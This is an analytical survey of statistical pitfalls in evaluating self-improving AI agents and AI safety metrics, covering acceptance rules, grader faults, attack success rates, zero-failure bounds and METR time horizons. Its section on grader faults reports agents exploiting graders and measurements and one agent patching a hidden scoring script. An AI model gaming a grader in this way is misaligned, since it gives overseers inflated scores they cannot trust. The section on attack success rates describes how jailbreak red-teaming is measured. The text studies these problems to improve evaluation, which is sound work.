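*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, October 2026) examined 114 studies, 90 of which describe their systems as recursively self-improving. Of those 90, 60% tested the result on tasks not used in selection, and 22% evaluated two or more complete reruns of the self-improvement loop. Independent human coding of a random sample gave lower figures, 45% and 14%.

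A good final agent does not show that the loop has become better at making improvements. Testing that requires giving an earlier and a later version of the improving agent the same starting system and budget, then comparing what each produces. Of 26 studies that claimed a better improvement process, 4 did this. AIDE² reports a related test in which either a discovered agent or the human-built one did the rewriting. After three runs each, the average grades were 0.780 and 0.782, a result the paper calls inconclusive.

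### A stricter rule for keeping a change

The loop can require stronger evidence before it accepts a change. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) replaces the rule "keep it if the score rose" with an anytime-valid test. It runs the incumbent and the candidate on the same tasks and ignores tasks where both succeed or both fail. It starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 each time only the candidate succeeds and by 0.5 each time only the incumbent succeeds, and accepts the candidate if the stake reaches 20. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, Ville's inequality limits the probability of acceptance to at most 5%.

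PACE accepts a candidate after eight wins in a row, but a candidate that has lost once needs ten wins. With 40 tasks, PACE therefore accepts only candidates that get at least 8 tasks, or 20 percentage points, ahead.

ZayxShawn compared PACE with the ordinary rule on small Qwen2.5 models, with a second model editing their prompts. The tests used 40 tasks to decide which edits to accept and 120 others to check those decisions. In one experiment, the original prompt contained a harmful instruction that the editor could remove. The ordinary rule accepted about three changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them did not improve scores on the check tasks. PACE accepted only the removal of the harmful instruction. In a second experiment, no large improvement was available. The ordinary rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, while PACE accepted fewer than one on average. The smallest model's score fell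 4.9 points under the ordinary rule, but that figure is uncertain because there were only three runs.

These experiments suit a strict rule because the real gain was either very large or absent. Removing the harmful instruction raised accuracy by 57 to 74 points. Removing a milder instruction raised it by about 18 points, and PACE achieved an average gain of 14.

For smaller gains the cost is much higher. The stake grows in the long run only if the candidate wins more than 63% of the tasks on which the two agents differ, since

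$$p\,\ln 1.5 + (1-p)\,\ln 0.5 > 0$$

requires $p > 0.63$. An agent that wins 55 and loses 45, as in the earlier two-point example, would finish with a stake of about 0.0001. Adding more tasks would hardly help, because the stake tends to keep shrinking. Betting 10% of the stake instead of 50% would let such a candidate through eventually, but only after about 600 disagreements, or 3,000 tasks if the agents differ on a fifth of them.

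### An error budget for the whole run

PACE's 5% limit applies to each candidate. A loop that tests 200 worthless changes could still accept ten of them on average. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, limit the chance of even one false acceptance in the whole run. They allow the $k$-th test an error rate of

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)} = \delta\left(\frac{1}{k} - \frac{1}{k+1}\right),$$

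where $\delta$ is the total budget. The terms cancel when summed, so the total never exceeds $\delta$, however long the run lasts. With a 5% budget, the first test gets 2.5%, the tenth 0.045% and the hundredth 0.0005%. Failed tests use up budget too, but the loop can screen candidates on development data for free.

Wu and colleagues simulated 40 rounds of changes to a numerical-integration program. When the only check was an eight-task screening, 76.5% of runs accepted at least one change that was no improvement. Their method guarantees that this happens in at most 5% of runs, provided that it tests each candidate on newly drawn tasks once the candidate's code is final. With the paired variance used earlier, the method needs about 3,900 new tasks in the first test and 13,800 in the hundredth to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point gain.

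Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, builds this type of budget into a larger system for software tasks. He considers it unproven that the guarantees hold when an agent produces its own data and evaluator. In one run with each of two models, the system solved 4 and 5 more of 52 tasks than a control. Even if it solved every task that the control solved, the sign test would give p-values of 0.13 and 0.06. The live runs left out the test for accepting harness edits because it took too long, so they provide no evidence about that test.

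### Reusing the same tasks with a guarantee

Few developers have thousands of new tasks for every proposed change. REUSE, a September 2026 method by Sun, Zeng and colleagues, keeps one evaluation set throughout the run and limits what the search can learn from it. Their paper, *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026), identifies three causes of false acceptances: picking the best of several candidates in a round, testing over many rounds, and building later candidates from earlier results. The first two would remain even if every round used new tasks.

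The proposing model can use separate development data freely. From the evaluation set, it learns only which candidate was accepted, if any. Thresholdout and the Ladder also restrict feedback, and REUSE's proof, like the Ladder's, counts the possible histories. If there are $K$ candidates per round and the loop has accepted $p$ changes before round $t$, there are $\binom{t-1}{p}K^p$ possible histories. For each history, the next candidates are fixed without reference to the evaluation tasks, so an ordinary test of each one is valid. REUSE gives each test an error budget of

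$$\delta_{t,p} = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}\,K^{p+1}} .$$

Adding this up over all candidates and histories gives at most $\alpha$, so with probability at least $1-\alpha$, every change accepted during the run is a real improvement on the population of tasks. The guarantee requires that the evaluation tasks be a random sample from that population and have had no influence on development. A public benchmark that the proposing model was trained on does not qualify.

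REUSE uses part of its error budget for an exact sign test on the tasks where two systems differ, and the rest for a lower limit on the total improvement. Suppose there are 500 tasks, two systems differ on 100 of them, each round has eight candidates, and the sign test gets half of a 5% error budget. In the first round, a candidate must win 67 of the 100 tasks, a lead of 6.8 percentage points. In round 100, after three acceptances, it must win 89, a lead of 15.6 points. An uncorrected one-sided test would require 59 wins, a lead of 3.6 points.

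Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a much larger evaluation set. A language model proposed up to eight changes per round to a program that classifies forest cover, for 200 rounds. They repeated this 30 times and used 50,000 separate examples to judge whether each accepted change had helped. The table gives results for 2,000 evaluation examples.

| Rule | Final true gain | Accepted changes per run | False acceptances in 30 runs |
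|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the highest scorer if it beats the incumbent | 7.04 points | 13.0 | 75 |
| 5% test for each candidate, similar to PACE | 6.45 points | 6.4 | 4 |
| Bonferroni for all 1,600 possible tests | 2.35 points | 1.3 | 0 |
| REUSE | 7.02 points | 3.2 | 0 |

About one in five changes accepted under the ordinary rule was worthless, and the share under another score-based rule was 20.7%. The ordinary rule still produced a final program as good as REUSE's. A developer who only wants a good program would therefore lose little by using the ordinary rule, but one who reports every accepted change as an improvement needs the stricter test.

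The experiment does not show that counting histories was necessary, because Bonferroni's correction also produced no false acceptances. Thirty runs without a false acceptance are compatible with an error rate of up to about 10% per run. It is also puzzling that REUSE gained more than Bonferroni, because with eight candidates per round REUSE's threshold is stricter after about the first ten rounds. The difference may come more from how the methods used the development data than from the error budget. With 10,000 examples, the gap nearly closed, with Bonferroni gaining 6.90 points and REUSE 7.19.

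The ordinary rule also caused only mild overfitting, with the evaluation set overstating its final gain by 0.43 points. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) offer an explanation in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. They let research agents search for strategies using a validation set, then asked a new agent to reproduce the result from the training data and a very short prompt. Only a small number of strategies can be described in so few words, which limits how closely the search can have fitted the validation set. When they deliberately caused overfitting, new agents given short prompts could no longer reproduce the results.

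### Faults in the grader

All these tests assume that a higher score means better work. If a grader accepts only one answer format, an agent that learns the format will score higher on new questions without solving more of them. A confidence interval will correctly show that the score gain is real, and adding more tasks will only narrow the interval.

| Source of a gain | Same tasks again | New tasks, same grader | New tasks, sound grader |
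|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky attempts | Disappears | Disappears | Disappears |
| Adaptation to particular tasks | Remains | Disappears | Disappears |
| Fault in the grader | Remains | Remains | Disappears |
| Real improvement | Remains | Remains | Remains |

Zeng and colleagues found that grader faults explained most of the largest gains they examined. For each gain, they looked for the one-sentence instruction most responsible and added it to the original agent. Across 27 combinations of model and benchmark, this instruction recovered a median of 90% of the gain. It typically specified the format that the grader accepted. After the researchers repaired the graders, for example by scoring an answer's meaning rather than its wording, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

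A noisy loop tends to find such faults because fixing one, for example with a formatting rule that helps on most tasks, raises the score by far more than the noise. The loop often misses real improvements of two or three points.

Srikanth and colleagues tested whether AIDE² had learned to exploit graders. Agents tried to speed up GPU code as judged by a narrow measurement, and the researchers then checked whether the code was also faster in real training programs. The original agent exploited the measurement in 55% of 38 cases and the final agent in 32%, a difference of about two standard errors. The human-built agent did so in 39%, only three more cases than the final agent.

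One of AIDE²'s changes did affect grading. A hidden scoring script crashed on all test cases if any one failed, and the agent added a patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues describe the patch as a repair, which seems fair, but it can raise the agent's grade without improving its programs. Wu and colleagues' guarantee does not cover such cases, because it holds only if the agent cannot change the evaluator, the test data or the record of the error budget.

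Agents that write their own tests need the same separation. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' own tests with an evaluation hidden from the agents. Weaker agents damaged strategies that had worked, and their own tests were too easy to reveal it. Stronger agents were more stable but still misjudged how they would perform in use. The researchers let agents keep their own tests but added one that the agents could not change, a fixed comparison with the incumbent.

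## Adaptive choices in safety metrics, 2024 to 2026

Many safety metrics measure failures, such as the share of harmful requests that a model carries out. Selection can raise or lower these numbers, depending on who selects and why.

Suppose a model gives a harmful response 2% of the time, because 4% of requests produce a failure half the time and the rest never do. An evaluator looking for failures runs 10,000 requests once each and keeps the 200 or so that produced one. On these requests the recorded failure rate is 100%. If $p$ is a request's chance of producing a failure, the expected rate on a second run is

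$$\frac{\mathrm{E}[p^2]}{\mathrm{E}[p]} = \frac{0.04 \times 0.25}{0.02} = 50\% .$$

Both figures are far above 2%, because the evaluator searched for failures.

If a developer then changes the model's safeguards and scores it again on the same 200 requests, even a change that does nothing will appear to cut the failure rate from 100% to 50%. A safeguard that only learns to recognise those requests could score 0% without reducing failures on other requests. Choosing the safeguard with the lowest measured failure rate also biases that rate downward, an effect known as the winner's curse. If ten safeguards each have a true failure rate of 10% on 500 requests and their errors are independent, the lowest measured rate will be 2.1 percentage points too low on average.

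Scores on tests of dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, are usually biased upward because evaluators try several prompts and sets of tools and report the highest score. They do this to find out what the model could do with good support. If ten set-ups each have a true score of 30% and are tested on 100 tasks, the highest measured score will be 7.1 points too high on average, through luck alone.

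### One attempt or many

Red teaming looks for a model's weaknesses by trying to make it misbehave. Its usual metric is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the attempt succeeds. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that studies use this name for different quantities. Some make one attempt per request, while others make many and count the request as a success if any attempt succeeds.

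If each attempt on a request succeeds independently with probability $p$, at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k .$$

The table applies this to two systems. In system A, every request has a 1% chance per attempt. In system B, the average chance is 2%, and the last two columns show two ways that average could arise.

| Attempts per request | A: all requests at 1% | B: all requests at 2% | B: 4% of requests at 50%, the rest at 0% |
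|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 18.3% | 4.0% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 63.6% | 4.0% |
| 392 | 98.1% | 100.0% | 4.0% |

If all requests are alike, the gap between the systems grows from 1 point on one attempt to 24 at fifty and almost disappears at 392. If B's risk is concentrated in a few requests, B looks worse than A on one attempt but much safer on ten. The curve $1-(1-p)^k$ flattens as $p$ rises, so for a given average one-attempt rate, variation between requests always lowers the many-attempt rate. Putting the average into the formula therefore overstates the many-attempt rate when requests vary.

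The evaluator needs results for each request separately. If $s$ of $n$ responses to a request were failures, the share of all possible groups of $k$ responses that contain at least one failure is

$$1 - \binom{n-s}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k},$$

which is an unbiased estimate of the many-attempt rate for that request. Averaging over requests gives the rate for the whole set.

Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison that reported success rates of 89% for one attack method and 31% for another on the same model, Llama 2 13B Chat. The first method had 392 responses per request to choose from, and the second had one. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 392 attempts 98% of the time, so the comparison does not show which method is more effective.

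To separate the effects, Chouldechova and colleagues collected 49 responses to each of 100 requests under each of 49 decoding settings. The success rate for one attempt stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the rate for 49 attempts rose with temperature. Higher temperatures lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it slightly above zero for others, so repeated attempts could succeed on more of the requests.

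In another test, they used no attack method and sampled 50 responses to each of 160 unmodified requests. For 83% of the requests, at least one response was judged harmful. The best method in an earlier study of the same model had scored 88%, also with about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges (the people or programs that decide whether a response is harmful), so the figures are not strictly comparable. But a new method tested with many attempts should have to beat repeating the unmodified request the same number of times.

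### When the maximum is the right estimand

A many-attempt rate is the right measure if a real attacker can make as many attempts as the evaluator did and can recognise a success. A one-attempt rate would understate the danger from someone who can resend a request fifty times, but it is the relevant rate for an ordinary user who asks once and acts on the answer. An attacker can immediately test whether a program works, but may not know which of fifty conflicting answers is correct.

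For dangerous capabilities, the natural estimand is the score under the best set-up that a capable user could find. Let $S_a$ be the score of set-up $a$, $\mu(a)$ its true success rate, and $\hat a$ the set-up with the highest score. Then

$$\mathrm{E}\big[\max_a S_a\big] \;\ge\; \max_a \mu(a) \;\ge\; \mathrm{E}\big[\mu(\hat a)\big].$$

The highest observed score overestimates, on average, the true score of the best set-up tried. A fresh score for the chosen set-up slightly underestimates it on average, because the evaluator may not have chosen the best one. Reporting both gives a rough range. Neither score accounts for better set-ups that nobody tried, so a fresh score can more easily support a claim that a capability exists than a claim that it does not.

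The worst case found by a search also needs to be confirmed with new attempts. If an evaluator tries 1,000 requests twenty times each, and each has a true failure rate of 5%, there is a 92% chance that at least one request will fail five or more times. Reporting a failure rate of 25% or more for that request would be wrong, and another hundred attempts on it would usually show this.

Repeated attempts to find a harmful response also turn up harmless ones that the judge wrongly flags. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, a system that never fails will appear to fail on about 40% of requests after fifty attempts at each. Running the request again helps if these mistakes are random. If the judge consistently misclassifies a certain kind of answer, only a different judge or a human reader can correct the result.

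Such errors can also create differences between systems. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, $t$ the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and $f$ the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. The expected reported rate is

$$t\alpha + f(1-\alpha).$$

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. The reported rates are 46% for the first system and 60% for the second if $t$ and $f$ are 76% and 16% for the first, and 90% and 30% for the second.

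### What a clean run can establish

For the most serious harms, evaluators hope to see no failures at all. If the true failure rate is $p$, then $n$ independent trials are all clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper 95% confidence limit of

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n} .$$

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this long-established bound to current safety benchmarks. Observing no failures in 520 trials gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 0.57%, or about one in 174, and observing none in 2,100 lowers the limit to 0.14%. The ordinary standard error would be zero in both cases. The table shows how often a system with a given failure rate would pass without a single failure.

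| True failure rate | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials | Trials needed to reduce this to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 29,956 |

Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks are informative about common failures but far too small for rare ones. Kaur also calculates how much a result should change someone's beliefs. With 520 trials, a run with no failures is about 14 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.5% as at 1%. For rates of 0.05% and 0.1%, the ratio is only 1.3.

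For failure rates around 1%, Kaur's paper finds that a clean run of 520 trials is stronger evidence than a single observed failure. Both results are evidence of safety. In 520 trials, a system with a 1% failure rate should fail about five times and one with a 0.5% rate about three times, so a single failure also favours the lower rate. Kaur treats whether a system can do something catastrophic at all as a separate question. A reproduced failure can answer it but a clean run can't, so the finding does not mean that a clean run outweighs such a failure.

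The zero-failure bound remains valid under one adaptive choice. The evaluator may stop at any time, provided that no trial has failed. If the true failure rate is $p$, the limit is too low only when about the first $3/p$ trials all pass, which has a 5% chance of happening.

Starting again after a failure removes this protection. Suppose a system fails on 1% of requests, and a developer tests it on 300 requests after each of twenty patches that do nothing. Each run has a 4.9% chance of showing no failures, but the chance that at least one of the twenty shows none is 63%. If every run used new requests, Bonferroni's correction for twenty runs would roughly double the upper limit on the failure rate, from $3/n$ to $6/n$. If the developer reused the same requests, the correction fails because a patch may have been fitted to them.

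Human red-teamers use each response to decide what to try next, so Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred attempts. A failure is informative only if the campaign would probably succeed against an unsafe system and probably not against a safe one. If the chances of success are 90% against an unsafe system and 10% against a safe one, failure is nine times as likely with the safe system. If they are 90% and 85%, failure is only 1.5 times as likely. Estimating the chance of success against an unsafe system requires running the same procedure on a model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur finds that developers often build such models but almost never report the result.

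Related trials also provide less information than independent ones. Anthropic's report on Claude 2 recorded harmful responses to 4 of 328 held-out requests, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. Anthropic sampled five responses per request but published only a rate per request, and Kaur notes that readers cannot calculate the rate per response from it.

### Forecasting the worst of many requests

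A deployed model may receive millions of requests, including some more dangerous than any in the evaluation. A bell curve fitted to the typical requests predicts these extremes poorly. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead models the extremes with extreme-value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples.

Their method starts from each request's elicitation probability $p_i$, the chance that one response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be measured even if no sampled response has shown the behaviour. In most experiments, the researchers calculated it from the probabilities the model assigned to a specific harmful output.

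1. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi_i = -\ln(-\ln p_i)$.
2. Take the ten highest scores in the evaluation.
3. Fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the much smaller share that corresponds to the worst request in deployment.

The straight line comes from the Gumbel distribution, a skewed distribution that the largest values approximately follow in many kinds of large samples. Suppose the most dangerous 1% of requests have an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and the most dangerous 0.1% at least one in 10,000. On the fitted line, each tenfold increase in the number of requests divides $-\ln p$ by 1.5. The forecast elicitation probability for the worst request is then 0.2% among 10,000 requests and 1.7% among 100,000.

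For $n$ deployed requests with one response each, the chance of at least one failure is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i),$$

which reduces to the earlier formula for $k$ attempts if all the probabilities are equal. Many small probabilities can add up to a high overall risk even if no single request is very dangerous.

Jones and colleagues tested forecasts on four models for 19 hazardous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 requests, and compared their method with a normal distribution fitted to all the scores.

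| | Extreme-value method | Normal distribution fitted to all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The extreme-value forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true worst case 72% of the time. Their average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining 28% must have missed by several powers of ten. Part of this error is unavoidable because the worst request in a deployment varies by chance. The forecasts also depend on only ten requests from the evaluation.

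Selecting the ten highest scores causes no winner's curse if the probabilities are exact, but it would if the evaluator had estimated them from a few sampled responses, because the highest estimates would include the ones most inflated by chance. The method also assumes that deployed requests come from the same distribution as the evaluation requests, and it does not cover an attacker who learns from each response. It also fails if a developer fixes the worst requests in an evaluation and then forecasts from that same evaluation, because the fix removes the part of the data that the forecast depends on.

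### Questions chosen because models refused them

Builders of safety benchmarks sometimes keep only questions that existing models refuse to answer, treating refusal as evidence that a question is harmful. This can favour the models used for filtering, whereas keeping questions that those models fail penalises them.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built *JMedEthicBench*, a Japanese benchmark of medical ethics, this way. They generated 3,350 harmful questions, showed them to five models, and kept the 1,935 that at least two models refused. They made these into multi-turn conversations, and two language models rated the safety of each response from 1 to 10.

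If five models each refuse half of the questions, independently of one another, then under such a rule each would have refused 58% of the questions that the filter keeps. A sixth model whose refusals are independent of theirs would still refuse 50%. If all six tended to refuse the same questions, the filter would raise every model's rate and the five models' advantage would shrink.

Liu and colleagues looked for this bias by comparing 15 models from the filter models' five families with three models from other families. The first group averaged 7.3 and the second 6.2. A rank test on the model averages showed no significant difference (p = 0.30), but the bootstrap interval for the gap, 0.03 to 2.11 points, excludes zero. Neither result is reliable with only three models in one group, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the rank test has little power.

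The other checks are also inconclusive. Claude Sonnet 4, the only evaluated model that had been used in the filter, scored 9.06, below Claude Opus 4.1 at 9.36, but Opus is the larger model and might have scored higher in any case. The first group's average falls to 5.96 without the Claude and GPT families, but leaving out the two highest-scoring families after seeing the scores is itself an adaptive choice.

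In a separate test, models did no better on conversations written by their own family, and Claude models did 1.11 points worse. This is evidence against an advantage from familiar writing, but the test did not address the filter. A direct test of the filter would rebuild the question set for each filter model, leaving out that model's own refusals, and score the model on the new set.

### Tuning on one set of tasks, scoring on another

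Some developers have promised to take extra precautions once a model's dangerous capabilities reach a threshold. A developer might therefore prefer a low score on the relevant test, so evaluators have to try hard to elicit what the model can do. METR, a non-profit that measures the capabilities of AI agents, has recommended since 2024 that evaluators do this elicitation work on development tasks and take the final score from separate test tasks.

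Evaluators may compare several versions of an agent on the development tasks, keep the best, and fix whatever makes it fail. The test tasks are held out, so a much lower score on them is a sign that the agent has been fitted to the development tasks.

METR's rule allows one exception to the separation. If a failure on a test task has a trivial cause that any competent user could fix, such as a bug that cuts off the instructions, evaluators may fix it and rerun the task, or count the task as a success. All other failures still count as failures. The decision to make an exception depends on the results, and it mostly raises the score.

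Suppose a model passes 40 of 100 test tasks, and a review finds that 6 of the 60 failures had trivial causes. Counting those as passes raises the score to 46%. If 3 of the original passes came from faulty grading and nobody checked them, the correct score would be 43%. METR permits corrections to undeserved passes but asks for clear evidence, because an evaluator could otherwise lower the score by dismissing successes. When the purpose is to detect danger, a small upward bias may be preferable to leaving that loophole open. The same score would be a poor basis for advertising the model or comparing it with a competitor's.

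### Why time-horizon intervals are lopsided

METR's best-known metric is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes on tasks that a model completes half the time. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes. The 95% interval extended 15.6 hours above that estimate but only 3 hours below it. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an even more lopsided interval for Claude Opus 4.6.

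| Model | Time horizon | 95% interval | Estimate divided by lower limit | Upper limit divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h | 2.3 | 5.5 |

Adaptive selection is not needed to explain this shape. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the wide intervals to the small number of very long tasks and to a benchmark that the best models had nearly exhausted. METR fits a curve on which the log-odds of success fall in a straight line with the logarithm of task length. If a model succeeds on a share $q$ of tasks of length $t$, and the slope of the curve is $\beta$, its horizon is

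$$h = t\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Suppose a model completes 60% of eight-hour tasks, and there are too few longer tasks to show where its success rate falls below half. Its estimated horizon is 15.7 hours if the fitted curve has a slope of 0.6, 12.6 hours if the slope is 0.9, and 30.9 hours if it is 0.3. Equal uncertainty about the slope in both directions therefore makes the interval extend much further above the estimate than below it. METR calculates its intervals by resampling the tasks and refitting the curve, which preserves this asymmetry, whereas an interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side would hide it.

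Selection could also bias the horizon estimate, and the interval would not include that bias. METR mostly builds tasks that current models cannot do but may manage within one or two years, and it acknowledges that this could introduce selection bias. Picking the model with the highest estimate adds a winner's curse, because the highest estimate tends to be too high. If two models have equal horizons, each estimate is as uncertain as Opus 4.6's, and their errors correlate at 0.7, the higher estimate is typically about 20% too high. That bias is small compared with the uncertainty in Opus 4.6's estimate, where the interval's upper limit is 5.5 times the estimate.

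The human time measurements and the shape of the fitted curve add further uncertainty. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in human completion times widened the intervals by 14%. Including failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but every variation changed the estimated doubling time by less than 10%. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) replaced the straight line with a flexible curve for 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes requires much less progress than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

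Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities needed for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. By METR's long-run trend of one doubling every six to seven months, the gap between Opus 4.6's estimate and its upper limit equals roughly 15 to 17 months of progress. A developer who wants to show that a model is below a threshold should therefore compare the threshold with the upper limit.

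### A correction for each metric

| Metric | Main source of error | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on requests found by a search | Too high for ordinary requests | Score a new random sample of requests |
| Failure rate after tuning a safeguard | Too low on the requests used for tuning | Freeze the safeguard, then use new requests, including new kinds |
| Attack success rate over many attempts | Changes with the number of attempts | Match the attempts to a realistic attacker and use the same number for every system |
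| Worst request found | Lucky attempts and judge errors | Repeat that request and have a different judge check the responses |
| No failures in $n$ trials | Limit too low if the developer patches and restarts | Use new requests for each run and divide the error rate among all runs |
| Forecast of rare behaviour | Normal distribution misses the extremes | Fit an extreme-value model to requests that played no part in tuning |
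| Score on questions that models refused | May favour the filter models | Rebuild the set without each model's own refusals |
| Dangerous-capability score | Luck raises it, weak elicitation lowers it | Tune on development tasks, score on separate test tasks and report any repairs |
| Time horizon | Too few long tasks | Add long tasks with measured human times and report the full asymmetric interval |
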